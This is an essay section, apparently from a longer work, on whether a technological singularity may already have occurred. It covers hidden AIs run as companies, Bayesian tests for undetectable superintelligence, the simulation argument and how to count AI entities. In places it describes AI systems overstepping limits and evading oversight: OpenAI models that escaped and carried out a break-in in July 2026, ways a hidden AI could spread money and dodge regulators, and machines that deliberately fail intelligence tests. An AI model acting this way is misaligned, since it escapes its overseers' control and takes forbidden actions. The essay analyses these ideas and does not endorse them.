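Another contributor to the same forum thread argued that the singularity has not happened if people can make plans for tomorrow, and mentioned needing to buy food later that week. This argument only rules out a singularity that makes everything unpredictable. Yudkowsky's chess spectator could predict the winner without predicting the moves, and people could likewise still expect to find food in the shops after losing control of larger matters.

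### AIs that hide

In his newsletter essay *Maybe the Singularity is Already Here*, Mike Taylor argues that the singularity begins to matter when AIs act as companies, whether or not any government allows it. An AI, or more likely a group of them, would start gathering resources in ways that kept it running, and it need not be conscious to do this. It could trade in cryptocurrency, and its suppliers would not care who paid them. Because it would trade better than any human firm, it would come to control capital, computing power and contracts, and it would be clever enough to get past regulators. Taylor suspects that AIs already run some hedge funds and private equity funds for their own benefit, and he asks readers for a reason to think this unlikely.

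His legal assumptions are less far-fetched than they sound. In the law review article *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) argues that a company with no human controllers would give an algorithm an identity under which it could trade and build up wealth without revealing what it was. Such companies would have their greatest advantage over human-run organisations in crime and terrorism. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) quotes LoPucki's explanation of why regulators might never find them, which is that "the controllers of non-publicly-traded entities are all invisible". An algorithm could also move its company from one country's law to another's, and taking away its rights would mean amending thousands of laws. LoPucki was warning that this could happen and did not claim that it had.

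Some governments may soon permit such companies openly. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). The article argues that the main problem is identification, because a court has to know which AI caused a harm. It proposes a registered company that people own and AIs run. If even a court has trouble telling AIs apart, one AI trading under many names would be hard to spot, as Taylor supposes.

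But staying hidden would limit what an AI could do. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which people secretly use artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) in places that allow only narrow AI. To pass as narrow, such a system can't be openly superhuman in many fields at once, which limits its power. A reply in *What are the chances that superhuman agents are already...*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent in hiding would avoid anything showy, and that social media bots already spread their activity over many accounts. An AI could spread its money over many accounts in the same way, but each account would have to stay small enough to look ordinary.

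A hidden singularity would also need things from people. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, one contributor expected that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity and that a small group might take off "beyond view". That group would still have to secure its physical necessities and protect itself from everyone else, so the two sides would stay in contact.

Scientists who write about extraterrestrials have faced the same problem. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) suggests that a superior intelligence could hide deliberately, even by surrounding Earth with a "virtual planetarium" that shows us an empty universe. Or it might not hide at all, and we might still fail to recognise it, as a sea anemone fails to recognise the diver who photographs it. The paper adds that aliens who don't interfere with us neither threaten nor benefit us. Similarly,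 an AI that hid perfectly and changed nothing might be superintelligent, but it would not have caused a singularity, because human affairs would go on as before.

### How little an ordinary world proves

Taylor writes that there is no reason to think a hidden singularity hasn't already happened. Bayes's theorem shows what is wrong with this argument. The theorem updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each hypothesis. An ordinary-looking world is equally likely with a perfectly hidden superintelligence or with none, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

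Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence exists, and that one in five superintelligences would hide successfully. They then observe that the world looks ordinary.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of an ordinary-looking world | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 90% | 100% | 97.8% |
| A superintelligence that leaves obvious traces | 8% | 0% | 0% |
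| A hidden superintelligence | 2% | 100% | 2.2% |

Belief in a hidden superintelligence rises only slightly, because one alternative has been ruled out. Belief in any superintelligence, hidden or not, falls from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent. An ordinary world is therefore good evidence against superintelligence in general. It is no evidence for the hidden kind, so Taylor's suspicion has to rest on what he believed beforehand.

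If a superintelligence hides well but imperfectly, evidence can accumulate. Suppose an audit of where advanced chips ended up would find something odd 30 per cent of the time if a hidden superintelligence existed, and 10 per cent of the time if it did not. A clean audit multiplies the odds that one exists by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Ten clean results from independent checks would multiply the odds by about 0.08, reducing a probability of 2.2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But the checks may not be independent, because a single trick that defeated one audit might defeat them all.

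Some versions of the idea rule out any observational test. *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* suggests that we may be living inside a large, advanced civilisation without knowing it, and that nothing can be said about civilisations able to fool our telescopes and space probes. If that is right, no observation can make the idea more or less likely. *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, another LessWrong thread, shows how hard it is to find a test. One commenter reasoned that a superintelligence's goals would show up as conditions that almost always hold, but the only candidate they could offer was the laws of physics. Another sensibly proposed setting the thought aside until someone found improbable events with no likely cause.

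The initial probability assigned to a hidden singularity should depend on whether anyone could have built a machine capable of causing one. In the Philosophy Forum thread, one contributor suggested that a singularity might have happened around 1990 and that the machines have been deliberately failing intelligence tests ever since. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^15 operations a second, whereas the fastest supercomputers of 1990 managed roughly 2 × 10^10. At that speed, simulating one second of a brain's activity would take roughly 14 hours or more. Better algorithms might need far less computing power than a brain, but they would have to make up a factor of at least 50,000 just to think as fast as one person. Hardware is a weaker objection for recent systems, but developers would probably retrain or discard a model that failed tests to hide its abilities.

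### What would be hard to hide

Vinge listed five routes to superhuman intelligence in *Signs of the Singularity* (2008), an essay for IEEE Spectrum's special issue on the singularity. People might build it in computers, or reach it by working more closely with computers or by improving the brain biologically. It might also consist of humanity together with its networks and databases, which he called the Internet Scenario, or of countless microprocessors embedded in everyday objects, which he called Digital Gaia.

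He thought the Internet Scenario would leave the most room to argue about whether a singularity had happened, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, since everyday objects would behave so strangely. In the Internet Scenario, everyone can see the people, networks and databases, but they can disagree about whether these together count as one mind. People disagree in the same way about markets and corporations, and Arbital's tests of speed, belief and strategy apply here too.

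In the same issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wondered whether a general AI already existed on Google's servers without anyone knowing. At a conference in 2007, he had asked Peter Norvig, a senior Google scientist, whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its network. Norvig said it had not. His answer was some evidence against such an AI, but almost none if the AI was trying to hide.

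Over the years, Vinge named several other signs:

- In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until there was true technological unemployment, and expected even radical ideas to become commonplace quickly.
- In 2008 he borrowed Hanson's picture of a shoreline between the tasks machines can do and those only people can do. What had once been a continent of human-only tasks was an archipelago by the end of the 1900s, and the water was still rising.
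- In the 2011 interview, he said people would know when things happened that no human could explain, or when they met people who said it had happened and who could outperform them at everything.

Technological unemployment would be hard to conceal, but a hidden AI need not cause any, since it could hire people. Unexplained events would be better evidence, but only some kinds, because scientists have always had unexplained observations and most turn out to have ordinary causes. A machine that worked on principles no engineer could state, or a stream of correct proofs with no traceable author, would be much harder to account for. AI systems produced remarkable proofs in 2026, but the companies that ran them announced the results within weeks or months.

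Hardware leaves traces too. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as roughly 80,000 American homes, and its builders, its owner and the power company all know it exists. A hidden AI could instead rent computing power from an ordinary data centre through the kind of company LoPucki describes. Nobody would ask what the machines were doing, but the company would have to pay its bills, so the AI would need an income.

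Taylor's AI would earn that income by beating everyone else in the markets. If it started with $10 million and doubled its money every year, it would have more than $300 billion after 15 years. In the United States, investment managers who hold more than $100 million in listed shares must publish those holdings every quarter, and investors study successful funds to copy them. The AI would have more to hide as its effect on the world grew. To avoid notice, it could split its money among thousands of small companies or accept lower returns, but either would make it slower or weaker.

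A gradual singularity would be easier to miss than a sudden one. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage in which Vinge imagined an experiment that finally worked and transformed the world "in just a matter of hours". Nobody could overlook a change that fast and that large. Vinge's notes for a later talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), give the reasoning of people who hope to raise human intelligence itself. They think that if you become steadily smarter, the singularity might be as easy to follow as past technological revolutions. But anyone who had not become smarter would face people like those in Vinge's 2011 interview, who would outperform them at everything.

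All these checks could miss a singularity in which people saw the machines and all their effects, and were wrong only about who was in charge. Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman beings who treated ordinary people kindly might give them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". To find out who was in charge, people would have to make a decision that the machines opposed and see whether it stood. OpenAI could still shut down the models that escaped in July 2026, which suggests that those models were not secretly in charge. But that case doesn't show how many other escapes have gone undiscovered.

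### The simulation argument

The singularity may also have come before everything we remember, if our world is a simulation that superintelligent beings created. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested this in a 1992 essay, "Pigs in Cyberspace". He expected the minds of the far future to have so much computing power that even an occasional interest in the past would lead them to replay human history many times. The replays would vastly outnumber the original, so he concluded that the present moment is almost certainly part of a replay.

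Bostrom made the reasoning precise in 2003, in "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", starting with how much computing a simulated history would take. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each lived 50 years with a brain that did 10^16 operations a second, all their thoughts would take about 1.5 × 10^36 operations. Bostrom put the speed of a computer with the mass of a planet at 10^42 operations a second, enough to run through every human thought there has ever been in about 1.5 millionths of a second. Simulating the physical surroundings would take more computing, but the simulators would need to work out only the details that somebody was looking at.

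A civilisation with such power is at what Bostrom calls the posthuman stage. The fraction f of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

f = f_P·f_I·N / (f_P·f_I·N + 1)

where

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to reach the posthuman stage
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in simulating their ancestors and able to do it
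- N is the average number of such simulations that an interested civilisation runs

The formula gives the fraction of all people who are simulated. If an average of H people live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman, then there are on average H unsimulated people and f_P·f_I·N·H simulated ones per civilisation. Dividing the number of simulated people by the total cancels H and gives the formula.

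| f_P | f_I | N | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

In the top row, only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and only one in a hundred of those is interested in simulating its ancestors. Even so, 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so there are a hundred simulated people for each unsimulated one, and f is 100/101. Because N could be enormous, f can be small only if f_P or f_I is extremely close to zero.

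Bostrom concluded that at least one of three statements must be true: almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage, almost no posthuman civilisations want to simulate their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. He thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly equally among the three, and did not claim that we are simulated.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread on living in a superintelligence's shadow defended the second statement, doubting that a superintelligence would want to create a medieval world full of suffering. For that to support the statement, almost everyone in almost every posthuman civilisation would have to share this moral objection, because a single enthusiast with a planet-sized computer could run a million histories in a few seconds. They might all share it if intelligence reliably brings compassion, but nobody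 knows whether it does.

### A singularity in someone else's past

Bostrom's formula does not require a singularity, since a civilisation might build up its computing power slowly. The philosopher Barry Dainton connects simulations to a singularity in *On singularities and simulations* (2012), which starts from an intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligences could create virtual worlds far larger and more complex than anything people can make, and Dainton thinks it possible, or even probable, that we live in one. The superintelligences might create simulated lives for entertainment or scientific experiments if their ethics did not stop them.

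According to Chalmers, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, because we are probably simulated beings created by superintelligences. Prinz also expected these creators to destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatened them.

Chalmers was sympathetic to Bostrom's argument but not to this last step. He expected most simulations to run with nobody watching. Scientists already leave simulations running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning, and superintelligent scientists might run millions of universes at once. They could also find ways to stop anything from leaking out. In that case they would have no reason to stop us, and our singularity could still lie ahead.

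Even if Dainton and Prinz are right, the singularity happened in the simulators' past, not ours. It was over before our world existed, so we would not have overlooked it. Our history would have no period before the singularity, so human affairs would never have departed from an earlier pattern. Human beings would not have lost control of their world either, since they would never have had final control of it. The simulation argument therefore supports only the claim that a singularity has happened somewhere, not Shalizi's claim about the nineteenth century or Altman's about 2025.

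If we are simulated, we are also in the position of Hutter's insiders. The simulators could speed up our world, slow it down or pause it for a thousand years between two of our seconds, and our clocks would not show it. It might not even be possible to say, in our years, how long ago their singularity happened.

### Objections to the simulation argument

Bostrom assumes that a mind does not depend on what it is made of, so a detailed enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. If such a simulation would not be conscious, then we are not simulated, because we are conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher of biology, and Conscious Entities (2014), a blog about the philosophy of mind, both question this assumption. The blog argues that to be conscious, a simulation would probably have to reproduce the causal relations in the brain. In a brain, one event causes the next, and there is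 reason to think computer simulations never preserve those relations.

Chalmers replies with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Your behaviour would never change, so you would keep saying that you saw bright colours. If chips could not support consciousness, your experience would have to fade while you sincerely reported that nothing was different. Chalmers finds this very strange, though he admits that it is logically possible. His reply is persuasive for chips that take over each neuron's work directly, but less so for a program that calculates what a whole brain would do, which is the case Bostrom needs.

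Uncertainty about consciousness greatly affects the result. Someone who accepts the top row of the table, but thinks there is only an even chance that simulated minds are conscious, should put the probability of being simulated at about 50 per cent, not 99. Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers gives such scenarios about 25 per cent. Dainton discusses another kind of simulation, which feeds artificial experiences to a living brain. This avoids the problem of consciousness, but each simulated person would need a real brain, so simulated people would be much less likely to outnumber unsimulated people.

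Other critics dispute the step from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that you are. Bostrom says that if 99 per cent of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no evidence about which group you are in, you should be 99 per cent sure that you are simulated. The result depends on who counts as having experiences like yours, a group philosophers call the reference class. Suppose each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, but only one in ten thousand includes the early twenty-first century, because most simulators prefer ancient Rome. For people who remember living in the 2020s, N is 100, and f falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. If simulators instead preferred the years just before a singularity, f would be higher than the formula gives.

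Bostrom can answer that he defined his simulations as complete histories of human thought, so each one includes every period. This fixes the formula but makes f_I harder to estimate, since a civilisation that enjoyed simulating Rome might never simulate a complete history.

The probability of being simulated also depends on the rule for weighing hypotheses. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If simulated minds are conscious, there are 101 times as many observers, so under this assumption the person who gave even odds to conscious simulations should now give odds of 101 to 1 in favour. Their probability of being simulated then rises from about 50 per cent to 98. Many philosophers distrust a rule that settles a question about consciousness merely by counting observers.

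The most awkward objection is that Bostrom bases his estimates of computing power on the physics of our world. If our world is a simulation, the simulators' physics may be nothing like ours. We would then know nothing about how many simulations they can run, so accepting the conclusion would remove the reason for believing it.

The usual reply treats the two cases separately. If we are not simulated, our physics is the real physics and the calculation stands. Unless f_P or f_I is tiny, most people like us are then simulated, and we must be among the rare exceptions. If we are simulated, the calculation may be wrong, but its conclusion about us is still true. Chalmers adds that being simulated would not make most of our beliefs false, because he regards virtual tables and chairs as real tables and chairs.

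This reply defends the claim that we may be simulated, but it gives much less support to the claim that a singularity has happened. If we can't infer anything about the simulators from our physics, we can't infer anything about them from our history either. They might be superintelligent machines that descend from people like us, as Dainton supposes, or beings who were always that powerful and never went through a singularity.

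## What kinds of entities would exist after a singularity?

The new entities would depend on which proposed singularity occurred. If Shalizi is right about the nineteenth century, they are markets, bureaucracies and large companies. If a singularity began in 2025 or 2026, they are language models and the agents that run on them. A hidden superintelligence would be a machine or a group of machines. The slowdown in population growth after 1960 created no new kind of entity.

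Writers have described the products of a singularity in five main ways: a single power that rules everything, a society of many agents, a technology for sharing human knowledge, an organism that combines people with machines, and a cast of characters that a model performs. The description we choose affects whether we think a singularity has happened, because someone looking for one giant mind could easily overlook a society.

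### One decision-maker or many

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world republic or even a moral code. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and the code might eventually coordinate the whole world.

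Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually. He pointed to the growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and added that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI could stop everyone else from catching up. The break-up of empires weakens the historical argument, since it helped to raise the number of United Nations members from 51 in 1945 to 193 today.

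No singularity so far has produced a visible singleton. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody can tax or disarm them all. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent singleton might stay almost undetectable by enforcing only a few background conditions, such as security. But a hidden singleton running today's world would have to tolerate the wars that states still fight.

The moral code fits the concept of a singleton awkwardly. Bostrom counts it as an agency "in the broad sense", but only its followers can notice a new danger or change its plan. So if we know that a singleton exists, we know that nobody can overrule it, but not what kind of mind it has, or whether it has one.

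In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect a new form of social organisation that combines billions of people with, eventually, trillions of AI agents. They think the usual picture of one enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence also came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on earlier knowledge, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was. In a real sense, they say, the explosion "is already here".

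Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Evans and his collaborators found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, in which several perspectives question and correct one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and rewarding correct answers was enough to produce it. Amplifying the debate improved accuracy on hard problems. The experiment is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that a model contains several minds, since a single novelist can also write an argument between characters.

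A society of copies also has less independent judgement than its size suggests. Suppose n copies of a model estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, a thousand copies are equivalent to about two independent estimators, while a thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten. Copies can still divide up work, but they are poor at catching mistakes that they all make.

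It can also be hard to tell who belongs to such a society. Evans and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, as an early glimpse of what they expect. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), the technology press first greeted it as a sign of human-level AI, but within days was reporting that people could control accounts and pose as agents. Tens of thousands of real agents were also active, but an observer could not reliably distinguish them from the people.

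Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) described a similar society in *A World of Views*. They count anything with some autonomy, intentionality and identity as an agent, including companies and cities. They think interactions among agents shape a society more than the agents' individual traits do. They expect that once technology has ended scarcity, loose coalitions will replace fixed hierarchies such as nation states.

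That last assumption is doubtful. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI cannot run without computing power, so AIs with long-term goals need resources as much as anyone. If AIs have to compete for resources, one may win, and the society could turn into a singleton.

### Technologies or agents

A year earlier, James Evans had co-written *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which gives a rather different account. It extends Farrell and Shalizi's 2023 comparison of language models with markets and bureaucracies to include print. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that intelligent agents perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals, whereas a large model summarises and recombines what people have already produced. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with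 a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data. People take the chatbot for an agent partly because they have always passed on knowledge through stories about invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

This account explains why models tend to do best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in new ones. It also fits Shalizi's view of history. In *AI as Social Technology*, he and Farrell call AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution," so on their view the entities of 2026 belong to a singularity that began two centuries ago.

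AI agents that act through tools do not fit Farrell and colleagues' account well. In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a break-in, which a library catalogue could not do. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be agents, but in March 2025 they thought all existing attempts at agents were very far from human abilities. People had set the models their task, which supports the account, but the models chose the break-in as a way to do it. A system that picks its own intermediate goals already has part of what Farrell and colleagues say is missing.

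### People and machines as one organism

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that the new entity might include humans. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they compare growing dependence on AI to the major transitions in evolution, in which units that once lived separately became parts of a larger individual. Complex cells, for example, arose when two microbes merged. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

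People could end up in a position similar to that of mitochondria in cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Hochberg thinks this change would not necessarily be a threat, since in many earlier evolutionary transitions the parts also lost their autonomy but more stable forms of life resulted.

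A merger of this kind requires more than dependence. Natural selection can act on a combination of human and AI only if the combination has offspring that resemble it. Rainey (2026) sets out three routes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*:

- **AI that persists without reproducing.** It changes which people thrive, but the combination has no offspring. Today's language models broadly fit this description.
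- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Separate AI lineages evolve and form lasting partnerships with people.
- **AI that children inherit.** Each child receives a system derived from the ones its parents used.

Under Rainey's classification, current AI has therefore not produced a new evolutionary individual. The third route would also be slow, because a human generation takes 25 to 30 years. Developers replace their models within months, so the AI would change dozens of times before selection had acted once on the human-AI pair.

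Companies might start reproducing sooner. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site, hire new people and have a second firm much like the first. Competition would then favour firms that copied themselves well, and those firms would tend to keep staff who followed the AI's routines.

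Even if a person and an AI merged successfully, they might not form a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but not cognitive ones. A driver may depend on a navigation system, for example, but the system is still an external aid. Nobody has shown that a person and an AI meet Shi's conditions for forming one mind, which are that they share lasting memories of events, that each side's recollection changes the other's, and that they use those memories across many kinds of task.

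### Characters that a model performs

People who talk to a chatbot may be talking to a character rather than a machine or an organism. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model continues text in the most plausible way, so if the text introduces a helpful assistant, the model writes what such an assistant would write. On this view, the assistant is a character, and the model is a simulator that can produce countless others and has no goals of its own.

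Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot can give consistent answers without ever settling on an object. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. They add that a hidden written note would fix this, and many current models do write such notes.

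Their account is weaker when the performance has consequences. If a character sends a real email, the recipient gets the same email whether the character is acting for itself or merely playing someone who does. They concede that the difference then starts to look "a little moot".

Later research has given more support to the idea that models simulate characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that further training then selects and refines one, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the supporting experiments. In the best known, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, while models trained on secure code did not.

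The explanation seems to be a "persona vector", a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers can induce the malicious behaviour by adding activity along this direction and suppress it by subtracting some. In another experiment, a team had three models play 275 roles, from librarian to ghost. In one model, four dimensions explained 70 per cent of the variation among the roles, although its internal activity had more than 4,000. The other two needed 8 and 19, so the way roles are arranged differs between models. In each model, though, the characters have identifiable causes that persist from one conversation to the next.

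### When it helps to ascribe beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, you use the laws of physics. In the design stance, you assume that the thing will work as its maker or evolution designed it to, so you can predict what an alarm clock will do without opening it. In the intentional stance, you assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

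Nobody could predict a chess computer's move by following its electrons, but if you assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, you can expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett held that if attributing beliefs and desires to something predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, then it really has beliefs, in the only sense that matters. You can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, but you could learn as much from its wiring diagram.

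The intentional stance works better for the characters a language model produces than for the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who accept a view close to Dennett's, think no set of beliefs and desires predicts a model's behaviour across all its conversations. The same weights can produce a patient tutor for one user and a villain for another. Within one conversation, a simple set of beliefs and goals usually predicts the behaviour quite well.

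In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as successful prediction, because two systems might behave alike for different reasons. Illusionists, as Keeling and Street (2026) call them, think the characters are only projections in the user's mind. Chalmers takes a middle position in the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, attributing at least "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models. The difference between a belief and a quasi-belief rarely matters for predicting what an AI agent will do next.

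### When a group is an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked what lets a group have beliefs and goals of its own. Majority voting is not enough, because the results can contradict each other even when every member is consistent. In their standard example, three people vote on a claim, on whether it implies a second claim, and on the second claim. Here is a version with a car company's board.

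| | Demand will double | If demand doubles, we need a new factory | We need a new factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can treat all members equally, treat all claims alike, and still guarantee complete and consistent judgements for every possible set of votes.

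A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions. The board could vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. It would then build a factory that two of its three directors think unnecessary. List and Pettit take this to show that a group agent is more than a summary of its members, although it has no mysterious mind apart from them. Someone predicting the company's next move would do better to study its past commitments than to poll the directors about the factory.

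The same problem can affect AI. Developers sometimes ask a model a question many times and keep the most common answer, which amounts to a vote among copies. If they do this separately for several connected questions, the winning answers can contradict one another even when each copy was consistent. Like a board, a group of AI agents needs a procedure for keeping its commitments consistent before it counts as one agent.

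### What counts as one AI

Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI to speed up its internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other AIs, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six things people might mean by an AI's self: the weights, a single instance, the collective of instances, the lineage of successive versions, the character, and the whole system with its tools and memory. The main philosophical candidates differ even in a simple case. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same chatbot. Ana's conversation starts on model A in New York, moves to a machine in Texas, and then switches to model B in California. Ben's conversation stays on model A, on the machine where Ana's started, but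 halfway through he tricks the model into playing a malicious character.

| What counts as one entity | Number | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 2 | A and B |
| The machine running it | 3 | New York, Texas and California |
| The model within one conversation | 3 | A with Ana, B with Ana, A with Ben |
| The whole conversation | 2 | Ana's and Ben's |
| A character within one conversation and model | 4 | Two assistants with Ana, an assistant and a villain with Ben |
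| A character across all of a model's conversations | 3 | A's assistant, A's villain, B's assistant |

Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract pattern that never changes during a conversation and behaves too differently from one user to the next. He also rejects the machine, because a conversation can move between machines and one machine can serve many conversations. He prefers the whole conversation, which he calls a thread.

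Beckmann and Butlin object that a change of model breaks important links to earlier processing. As a model writes, it uses stored results from its processing of earlier words. By the 101st token (a word or part of a word), even the fairly small Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and guided all of it. If a different model took over after two words, it would have those words but not Claude's plan, and might end the line with "habit". They conclude that Ana has talked to two minds, one after the other.

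Moving Ana's conversation from New York to Texas does less damage. The new machine usually has to process the transcript again, but with the same weights it gets almost exactly the same results, including any plans. Beckmann and Butlin also take the two character-based candidates seriously, if characters turn out to have clear enough boundaries.

The best choice depends partly on the purpose. Removing a dangerous tendency requires changing the weights, since the tendency would otherwise return in the next conversation. Someone who wants to know whether the AI will keep to a plan it made an hour ago needs to look at the conversation.

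### Could a nation or a company be conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that groups may already be conscious if materialism, the view that everything is physical, is true. The argument in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) starts from cases that most materialists accept:

1. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies were very different from ours. Denying this would be prejudice in favour of life on Earth.
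2. Some of these aliens might have brains whose parts were physically separate and exchanged signals. A conscious being therefore need not be in one piece.
3. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness does not require much intelligence.
4. The United States consists of separate parts that exchange enormous amounts of information. It pursues goals, monitors itself and issues reports about its own condition.
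5. So the United States is probably conscious too.

When Schwitzgebel announced the argument in *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open whether to accept its conclusion, reject materialism, look for a relevant difference between nations and animals, or distrust this whole style of reasoning.

The obvious difference is that the parts of the United States are themselves conscious. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), Kammerer uses this difference to defend an "anti-nesting principle", which limits when a conscious thing can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that Kammerer's version may not exclude all real groups, makes a group's consciousness depend on odd details inside its members, and seems designed just to avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious.

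A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block counts against the simplest version of the rule. Suppose tiny conscious creatures gradually replaced the matter in your brain and did exactly the same work. It would be strange if you stopped being conscious merely because they were conscious. But the rule captures a reasonable suspicion about the fourth step. When the United States issues a report about itself, a conscious official writes it, so we can explain the report without assuming that the country also has a mind.

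An anti-nesting rule would tend to rule out conscious companies and conscious combinations of people and AI, because both contain people. It would not rule out a conscious AI, whose chips are presumably not conscious. Even if an AI were conscious, the conscious thing might not be the character that users talk to. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch sees only two plausible candidates, the hardware that runs a model and the single burst of computation that produces each token.

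### A corporation and an AI system side by side

Two entities to consider are a car company with 100,000 employees and a 2026 commercial AI assistant that holds millions of conversations at once and can act through software tools.

| Description | The car company | The AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | No, since courts and governments can overrule it | No, since its developer can shut it down |
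| Society of agents | Yes, with fairly independent members | Partly, but its copies share their errors |
| Cultural and social technology | Yes, it stores and coordinates what its staff know | Yes, but it also acts |
| Evolutionary individual | Not yet, since it competes but rarely has offspring | Not yet, since it has no joint offspring with its users |
| Character | Only as a brand | Yes, with known internal causes |

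Some of these descriptions lead to different predictions. An agent looks for another method when its usual one is blocked. A chess program does this, but the lithium market doesn't. An experimenter could test the assistant by withdrawing a password it needs. The July break-in suggests that at least some systems would look for a workaround. The car company would also look for one, but through its employees.

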